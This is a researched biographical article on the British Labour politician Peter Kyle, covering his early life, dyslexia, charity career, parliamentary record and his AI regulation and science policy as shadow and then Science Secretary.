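# Peter Kyle: from charity work to UK Science Secretary and Business Secretary

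## Who is Peter Kyle, and how did he reach Parliament?

Peter Kyle (born 9 September 1970) is a British Labour politician and the Member of Parliament (MP) for Hove and Portslade, on the south coast of England. According to his official government biography, *The Rt Hon Peter Kyle MP*, he joined the cabinet on 5 July 2024 as Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, then served as Secretary of State for Business and Trade from 5 September 2025 to 20 July 2026. A Secretary of State heads a government department. A new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, replaced Kyle in the second post. Before Labour won power in 2024, Kyle had spent four years as a shadow minister, an opposition MP who questions a particular minister and prepares the party's policy in that area. UK Parliament lists four such posts for him: justice from April 2020, schools from May 2021, Northern Ireland from November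 2021 and science from September 2023.

Kyle started university at 26 and entered the House of Commons at 44. Most of what follows about his first 25 years comes from his own accounts in his maiden speech (an MP's first speech in the Commons), a graduation address, a Twitter thread and several interviews. These accounts mostly agree.

### School and dyslexia

Kyle grew up near Bognor Regis, in West Sussex, where his parents had moved from Liverpool. He spoke at some length about his father, Les, in his maiden speech, according to *Hove MP describes his path to Parliament in maiden speech* (le Duc, 2015), a report for a local news site. Les Kyle left school at 16, served in the Royal Navy, sold goods door to door and studied at night. He took a job with a fibreglass company in Portsmouth and owned it by the time he retired. Labour was then arguing over whether it had lost the 2015 election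 because it lacked "aspiration", and Kyle told the Commons that for him the word was "not an abstract".

His own schooling, at Felpham Comprehensive School in Bognor Regis, went badly. Linford, in *Peter Kyle, chair, All-Party Parliamentary Group for FE and lifelong learning*, a profile for the further-education newspaper FE Week, quotes him as having "hated every minute" of it. Two or three evenings a week the school kept him behind for remedial and handwriting classes. He got "terrible" results in his O-levels, the exams that pupils then took at about 16, and by his own account "screwed up" his A-levels, the exams for university entrance. (The CV printed with the profile puts his birth in 1963. That must be a slip, since Linford gives his age as 45 and the same CV would have him starting junior school at about 12.)

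In a graduation address that Brighton and Hove News published, Kyle described a "quack therapist" in London who made him wear a wooden contraption on his head every evening. He also recalled an English teacher who stopped a lesson to point out that a same-sex relationship in a book was not "natural". This was the time of Section 28, a law that barred local authorities from promoting homosexuality in schools, and Kyle, who is gay, knew nobody else who was out. Another teacher made him stand up and read Shakespeare aloud, one word at a time, and laughed at him. He has told this last story to GB News, on Twitter, and to the BBC in *Labour MP Peter Kyle on his acute dyslexia*. The accounts match closely, but they all come from Kyle himself.

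Accounts differ on when he learned that he was dyslexic. Linford writes that Kyle had his first formal test at 25 and that it gave him the reading age of an eight-year-old. GB News places the diagnosis during his time at university, which began a year later. Some short biographies say he found out at school, but he told the graduates that he found out only "later in life" and that his school did not recognise dyslexia as a condition. In *I'm dyslexic with a doctorate*, an edited version of the Twitter thread, Kyle (2019) wrote that his last assessment, at 30, put his reading and comprehension age at 8 years and 3 months. He probably took one test at 25 and another at 30, as a doctoral student, and GB News probably conflated them.

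The results at 30 were lopsided. He scored in the bottom 1 per cent for word comprehension and the top 1 per cent for word association. His workarounds in 2019 were low-tech: speeches printed on cream paper, and troublesome spellings learned as shapes, with the correct form of "lose" on his desk for several weeks. (As a minister he would also use AI tools.)

### The Body Shop and aid work

Kyle left school, in his words, without "any usable qualifications". He badly wanted to work at The Body Shop, the cosmetics chain founded by Anita Roddick, which had its head office near his home. After the company had turned him down for one job after another, he sat in its reception all day until somebody gave him an interview. He got what he calls the lowest-paid job in the company, typing invoices into the accounts computer.

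Kyle was bad at the work and went in on Sundays to hide how far behind he was. On one of those Sundays, the only other person in the office was Roddick, who showed him photographs from a trip to Brazil. Soon she was sending him to give talks at schools when she could not go. He was 18 when they met, according to Linford, and she remained his mentor for years.

From the office he moved to Children on the Edge, a charity funded by the Body Shop Foundation, and worked in Romania and across the Balkans during the wars of the 1990s. Short biographies disagree over whether he set up an orphanage in Romania or helped to set one up. He made a more modest claim to Linford, that he "went to live in Romanian orphanages" on projects Roddick had founded, so "helped" is the safer word. Some of the same biographies also place the aid work after university, but by his own account it came first and was the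 reason he went to university.

Once, while travelling with Roddick, Kyle complained that some people in the aid industry were not good enough to care for those in their charge, and asked what would stop him, with no training, from becoming one of them. She replied that he had done the work with his heart and should now shift it to his head, and consider university. Linford traces Kyle's political ambition to the same years, when he saw first-hand how decisions by governments, the United Nations and NATO affected people on the ground.

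### Three applications to Sussex

Kyle applied to the University of Sussex for its development studies, but it rejected him. At 25 he went back to Felpham and spent a year retaking his A-levels alongside 16- and 17-year-olds. His old teachers looked in because, he says, they "couldn't believe it was happening". He got the grades, but Sussex rejected him again.

Kyle's third application succeeded, but he has given different accounts of why. He told Linford that Sussex offered him a place only after Roddick, who held an honorary doctorate from the university, intervened. In the graduation address he mentioned the doctorate but not the intervention, and drew the lesson that too few people come back for a second or third try. Persistence plainly had a lot to do with his admission, but Roddick's help apparently did too.

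Records that do not depend on his memory begin at this point. *UK General Election sees two Sussex alumni join new Labour Cabinet* (Allen, 2024), written for the university, lists a BA in Geography and Environmental Studies with Development Studies in 1999 and a DPhil, Sussex's name for a PhD, in 2003. His thesis, *Building capacity for community economic development* (2004), is a case study of the Kat River valley in South Africa. In development studies, "capacity building" means strengthening the skills and organisations that people need to run their own projects, and Kyle applied the idea to the valley's economy.

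The library record dates Kyle's thesis to 2004, a year after the university's date for the degree. In his address, probably given in 2018, Kyle said he had graduated for the second time 14 years earlier, which also suggests 2004. Both dates would fit if he earned the doctorate in 2003 and attended the ceremony the following year.

### Film, the Cabinet Office and the charities

After his doctorate, Kyle and a friend, Rob Claisse, founded a film production company in Brighton called Fat Sand (Linford calls it "Fat Sands Films"). Kyle ran it for about 18 months. In 2005 he also helped run Celia Barlow's successful campaign to become Labour MP for Hove, the seat he would later win.

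In 2006 he went into government as an adviser to Hilary Armstrong, the first cabinet minister for social exclusion. Social exclusion meant being cut off from ordinary life by several problems at once, such as poverty, poor health and a childhood in care. Community Care, a magazine for social workers, reported at the time that Armstrong would head a new taskforce in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The taskforce replaced the Social Exclusion Unit, which dated from 1997, and its job was to identify the most at-risk households and children earlier, improve results for children in care, reduce teenage pregnancies and improve services for people with mental health problems. Armstrong held the post for almost 14 months. When she left, she told Community Care that her main legacies were early intervention and working with whole families instead of individual members.

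Kyle worked on social inclusion and early-years intervention as a special adviser, a political appointee who, unlike other civil servants, need not be impartial. Linford calls him a "policy adviser", which could also describe an ordinary civil servant, but the official list of special advisers in post on 24 July 2006, in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2006), shows Kyle and Anna Turley as the two in Armstrong's office. The Health Secretary's advisers on the same list include Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle as Science Secretary 19 years later.

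He left in 2007, as Tony Blair's government ended, to become deputy chief executive of the Association of Chief Executives of Voluntary Organisations (ACEVO), a membership body for charity leaders. Kyle had been there almost six years when *Labour picks candidate to contest Hove at the next general election* (le Duc, 2013) reported that ACEVO's members ran some 2,000 of Britain's biggest charities.

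Kyle told Linford that his biggest achievement there was setting up a commission on youth unemployment under David Miliband, the former Labour Foreign Secretary. ACEVO launched the commission in September 2011. Its report, *Youth unemployment* (2012), describes Kyle as one of five advisers, rather than a commissioner, who contributed so much "that they felt like members of the Commission". This is consistent with his having set it up, as a deputy chief executive might well do, but the report's authority came from Miliband and four others, including the economists Paul Gregg and Jonathan Portes.

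The commissioners found that nearly 1.5 million people aged 16 to 24, about one in five, were not in employment, education or training, and that a quarter of a million had been unemployed for over a year. They put the cost for 2012 at £4.8 billion to the public finances and £10.7 billion in lost output. They estimated that "scarring", the lower pay and further unemployment that tend to follow youth unemployment, would cost the Treasury another £2.9 billion a year and the economy another £6.3 billion a year in lost output. They put the total cost to the Treasury over the next decade alone at about £28 billion in present value. They identified "hotspots" in 152 local authority areas, where young people were claiming unemployment benefit at twice the national rate.

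The commissioners saw two overlapping problems. Employers' demand for young workers had weakened from 2004 and dropped sharply in the 2008 recession. But even in the boom years, some 7 to 9 per cent of young people had been heading for long-term worklessness from the age of 16, because the route into a job was so unclear for those who did not go to university. The commissioners dismissed immigration, benefit levels and the minimum wage as "largely red herrings".

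To raise demand quickly, they wanted the government to double the number of job subsidies available in 2012 by bringing forward spending on the Youth Contract, its planned package of support for young jobseekers. They also proposed a guaranteed part-time job for any young person who had spent a year on the Work Programme, the main back-to-work scheme. For the longer-standing problem, they proposed a national programme, Job Ready, to help teenagers before they dropped out, and local partnerships to pool scattered public money and take charge in each area.

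Kyle says the government adopted the report's key recommendations. This claim is hard to assess because some of the recommendations were to expand or speed up measures that ministers had already announced.

The report did change Kyle's own career. In 2013 Sir John Peace, who then chaired three of Britain's largest listed companies, including the bank Standard Chartered, recruited him as chief executive of Working for Youth. Some of the country's biggest businesses had set up the new charity, and Kyle's job was to meet the heads of large companies and persuade them to act on youth unemployment. He told Linford that one result was a Barclays scheme that gave apprenticeships to 5,000 young people with no qualifications. Both the number and the link to the charity are his own claims. He stayed for two years and was also a parliamentary candidate for nearly all of that time.

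### Winning Hove

Labour had lost Hove to the Conservatives in 2010. By 2013 Kyle lived in the constituency and had the kind of local ties that party members like in a candidate. He chaired the governors of one academy school, sat on the board of another and had been a trustee of Brighton's Pride festival.

Kyle was one of three men shortlisted for the candidacy. Greg Hadfield, a Labour activist, tried to have the process suspended, but the party refused. He complained that local officers had drawn up a long list of 16 men and no women, although party rules required a gender-balanced shortlist, as le Duc reported in *Party activist fails to halt 'men only' contest to stand in Hove* (2013). Kyle was not the obvious favourite. His rival Adrian Twyning, a hospital manager and former Army lawyer, had taken 40 per cent of the votes at the nomination stage, according to exit polls in le Duc's *Exit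 polls boost hospital boss hoping to win Labour nomination in Hove* (2013). The trade union Unite wanted the third candidate, Simon Burgess, a former leader of the city council and a long-time friend of Kyle's.

Party members chose Kyle on 15 June 2013. Unite's influence over Labour selections was a national controversy that summer, after allegations that the union had signed up members in Falkirk without their knowledge. A party insider told Brighton and Hove News (2013) that the Hove result showed Labour was not under the union's control. Kyle's opening pitch was mostly about local and economic issues. He told Scene Magazine, in *Labour chose Parliamentary candidates*, that residents were fed up with the lack of economic development and good jobs, and with money wasted on "poorly thought through traffic schemes".

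Kyle needed a swing of 1.9 per cent to win Hove (swing is half the change in the gap between two parties' vote shares). On 7 May 2015 he got about 3 per cent. UK Parliament's *General election for the constituency of Hove on 7 May 2015* records 22,082 votes for Kyle (42.3 per cent) and 20,846 for the Conservative, Graham Cox, which is a majority of 1,236. Le Duc (2015), in *Election result*, gave the majority as 1,234, but the vote totals in the same article give 1,236.

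The Conservatives won that election outright nationally, so Hove was a rare success for Labour. Kyle won even though Cox's share of the vote was 3.2 points higher than the Conservatives' in 2010. Labour's share rose by 9.3 points, while the Liberal Democrats' fell by 19.

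## What did he stand for in opposition, and what did he propose on AI?

Kyle, from the moderate wing of the Labour Party, entered the Commons a few months before the party elected Jeremy Corbyn, from its left, as leader. He spent his first five years as a backbencher and was often at odds with Corbyn. Hove re-elected him with 64.1 per cent of the vote and a majority of 18,757 in 2017, 58.3 per cent and 17,044 in 2019, and 52.4 per cent and 19,881 in 2024, by which time the seat was called Hove and Portslade.

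### Sports Direct and votes at 16

By the spring of 2016 Kyle sat on the business select committee, a cross-party group of MPs that questions ministers and others and publishes reports. The committee was investigating working conditions at a warehouse in Shirebrook, Derbyshire, run by the sportswear chain Sports Direct. In May the company's founder, Mike Ashley, accused Kyle of making "defamatory comments" and called on him to stand down from the committee. Kyle stayed, and he was among the MPs who questioned Ashley at a hearing in June. Ashley conceded that some workers had in effect earned less than the minimum wage, because they had to queue for security searches in their own time. In its report that July, the committee compared the warehouse to a Victorian workhouse. Kyle remained a member until 2020.

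He also kept up his interest in youth unemployment. In 2016 he and the local council promised to create 1,000 apprenticeships in 1,000 days.

In May 2018 the Commons debated Kyle's bill to lower the voting age from 18 to 16. It was a private member's bill, introduced by a backbencher rather than the government. The Commons sets aside only a few Fridays a year for such bills, so opponents can usually stop one by talking until the time runs out. Conservative MPs did this to Kyle's bill, and the House never voted on it.

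### Corbyn and Brexit

In the 2015 leadership contest, Kyle backed Liz Kendall, who came last, and warned that Corbyn would be an "electoral disaster". That December he was one of 66 Labour MPs who voted for air strikes on Islamic State in Syria, which Corbyn opposed. In 2016 he supported Owen Smith's failed attempt to replace Corbyn. In July 2019, during the party's dispute over antisemitism, Kyle asked Corbyn at a meeting of Labour MPs to consider what it was about his "world view" that had attracted "these people" to Labour.

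He also went against his party's leadership on Brexit. He had campaigned to stay in the European Union, and in June 2018 he defied the Labour whip (the party's instruction on how to vote) to support staying in the European Economic Area, which would have kept Britain in the EU's single market.

By early 2019 the Commons had heavily rejected Theresa May's withdrawal agreement, but no other plan had a majority either. Kyle and Phil Wilson, the Labour MP for Sedgefield, suggested that MPs who disliked the agreement let it through Parliament on condition that it went to a referendum. Britain would leave on those terms if voters confirmed the deal and stay in the EU if they rejected it. This was difficult because both sides had to take a risk they had spent two years avoiding. Remainers would have to help pass a Brexit deal, and Conservatives would have to accept a referendum that might cancel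 Brexit.

The Commons voted on the idea twice, in rounds of non-binding "indicative votes" meant to show what MPs might accept. Both times, the motion would have stopped the government from ratifying any withdrawal agreement until the public had approved it, but it left out the other half of the trade, which was approval of May's agreement. On 27 March Margaret Beckett, a former foreign secretary, moved it and lost by 268 votes to 295. On 1 April Kyle moved it himself and lost by 280 to 292. His motion won more votes that evening than one for a customs union with the EU, but the customs union motion came closer to passing, losing by 273 to 276, as Garnier (2019) recorded for his constituents in *2nd Indicative Votes*.

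Kyle and Wilson said they would bring the plan back if Boris Johnson, May's successor, returned from Brussels with a deal. Kyle also worked with Tom Watson, Labour's deputy leader, to make a confirmatory referendum party policy. Labour promised one in the December 2019 election and lost badly. Kyle told Corbyn to resign and blamed the defeat on "dissatisfaction with our leadership and seeming incompetence" rather than the party's position on Brexit. He had campaigned for that position, so he was not a neutral judge, and many of the seats Labour lost had voted to leave. By September 2022 he was telling the party to accept Brexit and offer a "positive vision" of Britain outside the EU.

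### Justice, schools and Northern Ireland

Kyle had wanted Jess Phillips to succeed Corbyn, but Keir Starmer won and made him shadow minister for victims and youth justice in April 2020. Kyle campaigned to change the law on "sex for rent", where landlords demand sex from tenants in place of money. In February 2021 he presented a bill that would have required the authorities to read victims their rights at the same time as they read the accused theirs. It would also have given people who suffer persistent antisocial behaviour the same rights as victims of crime, and created a register of officials whose departments routinely ignored victims' rights. The victims' commissioner for England and Wales would have become independent of government and free to start investigations. Like almost all opposition bills of this kind, it did not become law.

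He moved to the schools brief in May 2021, and says he was "punching the air with joy" when Starmer offered him the job. In Tes' *10 questions with... Peter Kyle* (2021), an interview with the teachers' magazine, he said that as education secretary he would start by trying to put a great teacher in every classroom, which he considered the biggest driver of improvement. He wanted to make state schools so good that private ones became "irrelevant", rather than outlaw private schools, and he had been visiting private schools to learn from them. He compared the government's record to the progress of a drunk driver, though he accepted that teaching had improved under the Conservatives. He hoped that schools in 30 years' time would be "packed full of technology".

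On 29 November 2021 he moved again, to the post of shadow Northern Ireland secretary, which he held until September 2023. The main dispute was over the Northern Ireland Protocol, the part of the Brexit settlement that avoided a hard border with the Republic of Ireland by keeping Northern Ireland under many EU rules on goods. This required checks on goods arriving from Great Britain, which unionists resented. In 2022 the government introduced a bill to override parts of the Protocol without the EU's consent. Kyle opposed it for Labour and argued for negotiated changes, and the party backed the Windsor Framework, the revised agreement Rishi Sunak reached with the EU in 2023.

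He also led Labour's opposition to the bill that became the Legacy Act. The act offered conditional immunity to people who gave information about killings during the Troubles, the conflict of roughly 1968 to 1998, and barred new inquests and civil cases. Northern Ireland's main parties all opposed it, and Labour promised to repeal it. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 requires the Secretary of State to call a border poll, a referendum on a united Ireland, if a majority for unity looks likely. Kyle said he would call one if that condition were met.

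### Shadow science secretary

Starmer made Kyle shadow science secretary on 4 September 2023. The government had created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February, but Labour had left the matching shadow cabinet post empty until Kyle's appointment, according to Times Higher Education's *Starmer picks Peter Kyle as shadow science secretary* (2023). People in Westminster had expected the job to go to Darren Jones, who knew the technology industry well. Little in Kyle's career had prepared him for it, and he had two months until Sunak hosted the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park.

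Kyle's first message was about growth. At Labour's conference in Liverpool in October, he said that a Labour government would reduce regulation on companies developing and using AI, and would "put it to work for everyone from every background". Trade unions were unhappy and worried about "rampant profiteering" and intellectual property, since companies train AI models on other people's writing, music and images.

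Kyle's junior colleagues criticised the coming summit for its focus on extreme risks. Alex Davies-Jones, the shadow tech minister, thought the government should worry less about AI "blowing up the world" and more about jobs, privacy, disinformation and bias, according to UKTN's *Labour slams ‘tech bro’ Sunak’s approach to AI* (2023). Matt Rodda, who covered AI for Labour, complained that ministers were neglecting its "incredible economic potential". Three weeks later, Kyle's main proposal on AI safety targeted the most powerful models.

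### Faster regulators and longer budgets

Before that, Labour had announced a Regulatory Innovation Office to oversee regulators on 29 October 2023, according to Banbury FM's *Labour announces plans for innovation watchdog to improve access to treatments* (2023). In its press release for the launch, *Labour will end regulatory backlogs*, the party complained that a company with a new product could need approval from as many as 11 regulators. The medicines regulator had had a backlog of 966 clinical trial applications earlier that year.

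The office was to set targets for how quickly regulators made decisions, compare them with speeds abroad, and publish the results. It would also tell regulators which technologies to prioritise, following the government's industrial strategy. It would strengthen the Regulatory Horizons Council, an advisory body set up in 2019, by requiring ministers to reply to its reports by a deadline. Kyle said that good regulation was "essential to build safety and public trust", but that decisions had to come quickly.

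The plan relied on targets, publicity and clearer priorities, and did not remove any particular rule. The party expected regulators to speed up in the key areas "within their existing resource levels". That was optimistic, because if a backlog comes from a shortage of qualified staff, a target mostly changes which applications wait longest.

The other proposal for researchers and businesses was to give research institutions budgets lasting ten years. The reasoning, as Kyle explained it to Dawood, in *Will Labour grasp the opportunities of new technology?*, an article for the New Statesman in November 2023, was that private investors would put more money into a field if they could count on public funding for longer than the existing system allowed. He returned to both ideas in March 2024 in a speech to techUK, the industry's trade body. According to UKTN's *Labour to publish AI strategy and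 revamp tech regulation, says Peter Kyle* (2024), he also promised an AI strategy on how businesses and public services could take up the technology, and said he would shorten the time DSIT took to carry out a research programme, which could be more than two and a half years. He wanted "the next 10 DeepMinds" to start and grow in Britain. (DeepMind is the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014.)

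### Binding duties on the most powerful models

Kyle announced the first of his safety proposals on 2 November 2023, as the Bletchley summit closed. A Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation" of what he called "the small group of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology*. Unchecked, he said, such models could spread misinformation, undermine elections and help terrorists build weapons. These companies make frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and he proposed three duties for them:

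- to tell the government before training a model above a certain level of capability
- to carry out safety tests under independent oversight
- to protect their systems with strong information security, so that dangerous technology did not spread

The first duty is the most unusual because it applies before the model exists. A government that hears of a model only at its release has little time to react. But nobody can measure the capability of a model that has not yet been trained, so a law would need a substitute measure, such as the amount of computing power the company plans to use. Kyle did not say where the threshold would be. Dawood found that Labour had not decided whether to create a new regulator or give the job to an existing one. Lucy Powell, who had previously covered digital policy for Labour, had suggested licensing AI as governments license medicines and nuclear power, and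 frontbenchers were still discussing the idea.

Kyle attacked Sunak as an "inaction man" who had warned of grave dangers and then said he would not rush to regulate. Their positions were closer than this attack suggests. Lloyd (2023), in *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements*, reported that Sunak accepted at the summit that "binding" rules would probably be necessary. Sunak thought a voluntary agreement was quicker, and he had just secured one under which leading AI companies would let governments help test new models before and after release.

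In the Commons, Kyle treated the point as a matter of business as well as safety. Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024) records that on 10 January 2024 he told ministers that the companies he met were excited by AI but "deeply frustrated by the Government's uncertainty over regulation". The government had promised to respond to the consultation on its white paper, a document setting out planned policy, by the end of 2023, and had missed the date.

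On 4 February, Kyle told the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg that Labour would replace the voluntary Bletchley agreement with a "statutory code", according to Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*. Companies would have to hand over all their test data and tell the government what they were testing for. The results would go to the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak had set up to test frontier models, so that it could "reassure the public that independently, we are scrutinising" the most advanced work.

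He drew an analogy with social media, where he said politicians and regulators had been "behind the curve". They had waited until the services were part of everyday life and the harm to children was plain, by which time acting was much harder. The comparison is a good reason to start early, but it gives little guidance on what the rules should be. The harms of social media came largely from how ordinary people used finished products, so test data from a laboratory might not have revealed them.

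Outside reactions were mixed. In Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data*, Victor Botev, of the AI start-up Iris.ai, welcomed more openness and said that OpenAI was "anything but open". Tim Wright, a technology lawyer at the firm Fladgate, found the plans "laudable at first blush" but thought they needed much more work to avoid putting off investors.

The government published its delayed response two days after the interview. It raised the possibility of "targeted binding measures" on the most advanced models but, as Manancourt, Bristow and Clarke (2024) pointed out in *Rishi bides his time on AI*, set no test for when they would be needed. Kyle took this up on 21 February, saying that the government's own paper accepted that every country would need mandatory reporting on frontier AI, and that the United States and the EU had "already done it" (Hansard,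 *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024). Michelle Donelan, the Science Secretary, replied that Britain had the first institute in the world to test models before release. Kyle was right about the United States, where President Biden had ordered developers to report on their most powerful models. The EU had agreed on its AI Act but not yet adopted it.

By the election campaign his tone had softened. At London Tech Week on 12 June 2024 he promised to put the AI Safety Institute "on a statutory footing", meaning that an Act of Parliament would establish it, and to make frontier laboratories release their safety data. But *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety* (Davies, 2024) quotes him as adding that "we don't seek to disrupt the voluntary code". The law would hold companies to standards they had already accepted and apply them to newcomers too. This looks narrower than the November 2023 plan,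 under which companies would have reported to the government before training a model.

Kyle spent much of that speech on growth. He cited a scenario from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, in which widespread use of AI would be worth £75 billion to the economy by the fifth year, and accused the government of having "left it on the table". He gave few figures for Labour's own plans. He did not say how much his proposed National Data Library would cost, and he offered no new money for the semiconductor industry.

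Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* noted that this was much narrower in scope than the EU's AI Act. The day after the election, Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, expected the law to largely formalise AI companies' voluntary commitments. Kyle never got such a law through Parliament as a minister, and in 2026 Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* still argued for one.

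### Washington and his mother's cancer

Kyle gave the Kuenssberg interview at the start of a visit to the United States. Donors paid for the trip, according to Parallel Parliament's *Peter Kyle Financial Disclosures*. Manancourt and colleagues reported that on 5 February he met officials from the National Security Council, the Department of Commerce and the National AI Advisory Committee in Washington. He also planned talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Google, Apple and Oracle, and with two of the leading frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The law he proposed would cover several of these companies.

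The party presented the trip mainly as a search for ways to improve public services, such as faster cancer scans and lesson plans suited to each child. In *Labour’s Peter Kyle set for AI talks with tech giants*, Daly (2024) quoted Kyle as saying he had seen AI tools that he believed "would have caught my mum's cancer earlier". She had died of lung cancer in 2012. Kyle wrote in the Daily Telegraph that it had gone undiagnosed for 18 months, although she had seen doctors about the pain "numerous times". He said that getting the technology into use was "personal" because it could keep families together for longer.

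People often die of lung cancer because it is diagnosed late, so earlier detection is a sensible goal for AI. Whether AI would have helped his mother depends on what delayed her diagnosis. Software that reads scans can find a tumour that a radiologist has missed, but it can't help a patient whose doctors have not ordered a scan.

Andrew Griffith, the Conservative science minister, said that Labour could not explain how it would help businesses use AI safely "because they do not have a plan". Kate Bell, assistant general secretary of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, said that AI was already influencing "how people are hired, performance-managed and fired" and that employment law was "way behind the curve", according to Morning Star's *TUC makes urgent call for new AI laws*.

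### Did the lighter rules and the binding duties conflict?

Kyle's proposals for a Regulatory Innovation Office and for binding duties on AI developers mostly did not conflict, because they applied to different companies. The office was for businesses such as a medical start-up waiting for permission to run a trial, while the duties were for a handful of laboratories, most of them American. On 26 July 2024, three weeks after taking office, Kyle (2024) told Parliament in *AI Opportunities Action Plan* that the planned law would "avoid creating new rules for those using AI" and apply only to the few developers of the most powerful models. He also argued that the law would help growth by "ending regulatory uncertainty" for developers. He had made the same complaint in January, when he said that businesses suffered from not knowing what the rules would be.

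Kyle's lighter rules and binding duties could apply to some of the same companies. In October 2023 he had offered lighter rules to companies that developed AI as well as to those that used it. A British start-up that became the next DeepMind would at some point cross the threshold for the binding duties, but without a definition of "most powerful", founders and investors could not tell when.

The sharper conflict was with the unions. A law confined to a few frontier developers, with no new rules for users of AI, would not cover employers who use software to sift job applicants or decide whom to dismiss, and would leave the TUC's complaint about hiring and firing to employment law. While Labour was in opposition, Sifted's *UK Labour has a plan for British startups* reported that the party was debating whether to regulate algorithms in the workplace, and that insiders thought the Conservatives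 had neglected bias, the effects on workers and breaches of intellectual property.

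## What did he do as Science Secretary?

Kyle ran DSIT for 14 months and began by expanding it. On 8 July 2024 he announced that three teams of digital specialists would move there from the Cabinet Office: the Government Digital Service, which runs the government's website, GOV.UK; the Central Digital and Data Office, which set technical standards for other departments; and the Incubator for AI, which built AI tools for public services. DSIT would become the "digital centre of government", according to its press release, *DSIT bolstered to better serve the British public through science and technology*.

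Until then DSIT had mostly funded research. At a Commons hearing in December 2024, Kyle denied moving the teams to "hoard power" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). He supervised the digital work jointly with Pat McFadden at the Cabinet Office and Darren Jones at the Treasury. Other departments had to refer any non-critical digital spending above £1 million to the centre of government for checking.

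In November 2024 DSIT began testing a GOV.UK chatbot with 15,000 businesses. Officials had advised Kyle to keep as far away from the first version as possible, but he launched it himself and arranged to be filmed using it. At one point it spoke French. He told the MPs that he wanted to "own the risk", so that officials would not hold back for fear of embarrassing him.

He also asked for an app with a digital wallet, a chatbot and a digital driving licence. In *Peter Kyle’s speech at Google Cloud Summit London*, Kyle (2025) said officials first told him this could not be done in a five-year parliament, then a week later said it would take three years. The app came out within one year, though the other features were still to come when he spoke.

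### Vallance and the research budget

On the day Kyle took office, Starmer made Sir Patrick Vallance science minister, with a peerage so that he could sit in the House of Lords, as Times Higher Education's *Sir Patrick Vallance joins Labour government as science minister* (2024) reported. Vallance had been the government's chief scientific adviser during the Covid-19 pandemic. Fraser, in *Peter Kyle*, an interview from the autumn of 2024, tells how Kyle recruited him. As shadow science secretary, Kyle had asked Vallance to "sense check a whole bunch of things". One meeting led to regular ones, and the two found that they agreed on what a Labour government should do. (Fraser writes that Vallance was still the scientific adviser at the time, but he had left that job in the spring of 2023, before Kyle got the science brief.)

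Some peers wondered whether Kyle would give science enough attention. At a House of Lords Science and Technology Committee hearing on 5 November 2024, the chair said she could hear his passion for digital and AI, and asked whether the rest of his brief would "get airtime" (*Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, transcript, 2024). Kyle assured her it would, pointing out that the Chancellor had just raised public spending on research and development to more than £20 billion, and DSIT's own research budget by 8.5 per cent in real terms.

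In December Kit Malthouse, a Conservative on the Commons committee, asked how much of that increase would go back to the Treasury through higher employers' national insurance. Kyle said he could not say because he had not yet allocated the money. He intended to prioritise "really ruthlessly" and had already stopped some of the programmes he inherited. The ten-year research budgets he had promised in opposition would now be limited to "certain circumstances", mainly where they would attract private investment.

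### The supercomputer he shelved and then funded

In August 2024 BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reported that the new government had dropped two computing projects announced under Sunak. One was an £800 million "exascale" supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, which would have been 50 times faster than any machine in Britain. The other was £500 million for the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power for AI. The Resource kept a further £300 million because that money was already in place, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*. One technology businessman called the decision to drop the projects "idiotic". Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for its supercomputer.

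Kyle defended himself by saying that the Conservatives had announced the projects without budgeting for them. Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) reported that he denied to the Lords committee having cut anything, since in his view there had never been a real programme to cut. He said that nobody had been able to show him a DSIT document confirming the funding. By January he was calling the plans "a fraud committed on the scientific community".

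Andrew Griffith, Kyle's Conservative shadow, replied that officials had expected DSIT to underspend that year. But an underspend in one year would not have shown that anyone had set aside £800 million for a machine that would take several years to build, so Kyle seems to have been right, at least about the accounting.

The government could still have chosen to find the money, and ten months later it did. On 11 June 2025 the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, confirmed up to £750 million for a national supercomputer at Edinburgh, nearly the original sum. Starmer had just promised another £1 billion for AI computing, as DSIT noted in *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*.

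### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

In July 2024 Kyle asked Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who had helped organise the Bletchley summit, to work out how Britain could get more economic benefit from AI. Clifford's recommendations were due in September, and the government published them with its response on 13 January 2025.

The plan was mostly about increasing the supply of computing power, electricity, data and skilled people. The government would expand the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. It would create "AI growth zones", where data centres would get easier planning approval and better access to power. The first would be at Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, with a data centre starting at 100 megawatts and perhaps growing to 500. A new unit would support British companies at the frontier of AI, and a National Data Library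 would open public-sector data to researchers.

Kyle told the Commons that he was accepting all 50 recommendations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 13th January 2025* (2025). In the written response he presented to Parliament that day, however, the government only "partially" agreed to create a copyright-cleared set of British media for training AI, and to explore how the immigration system could attract graduates from leading AI universities. It gave six recommendations on data the same word-for-word answer, that DSIT agreed and would "explore" how to carry them out.

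Alan Mak, for the Conservatives, complained that the plan came with no new money and asked what ministers would cut to pay for it. Kyle did not answer the question, and instead emphasised the £14 billion that companies had newly promised to invest, on top of £25 billion promised since the election. In December, Malthouse had asked him for a list of an earlier batch of such promises so that MPs could check on them later, saying that investments announced in this way often "never quite transpire".

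### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would get a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also assess frontier models with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and test models from any country.

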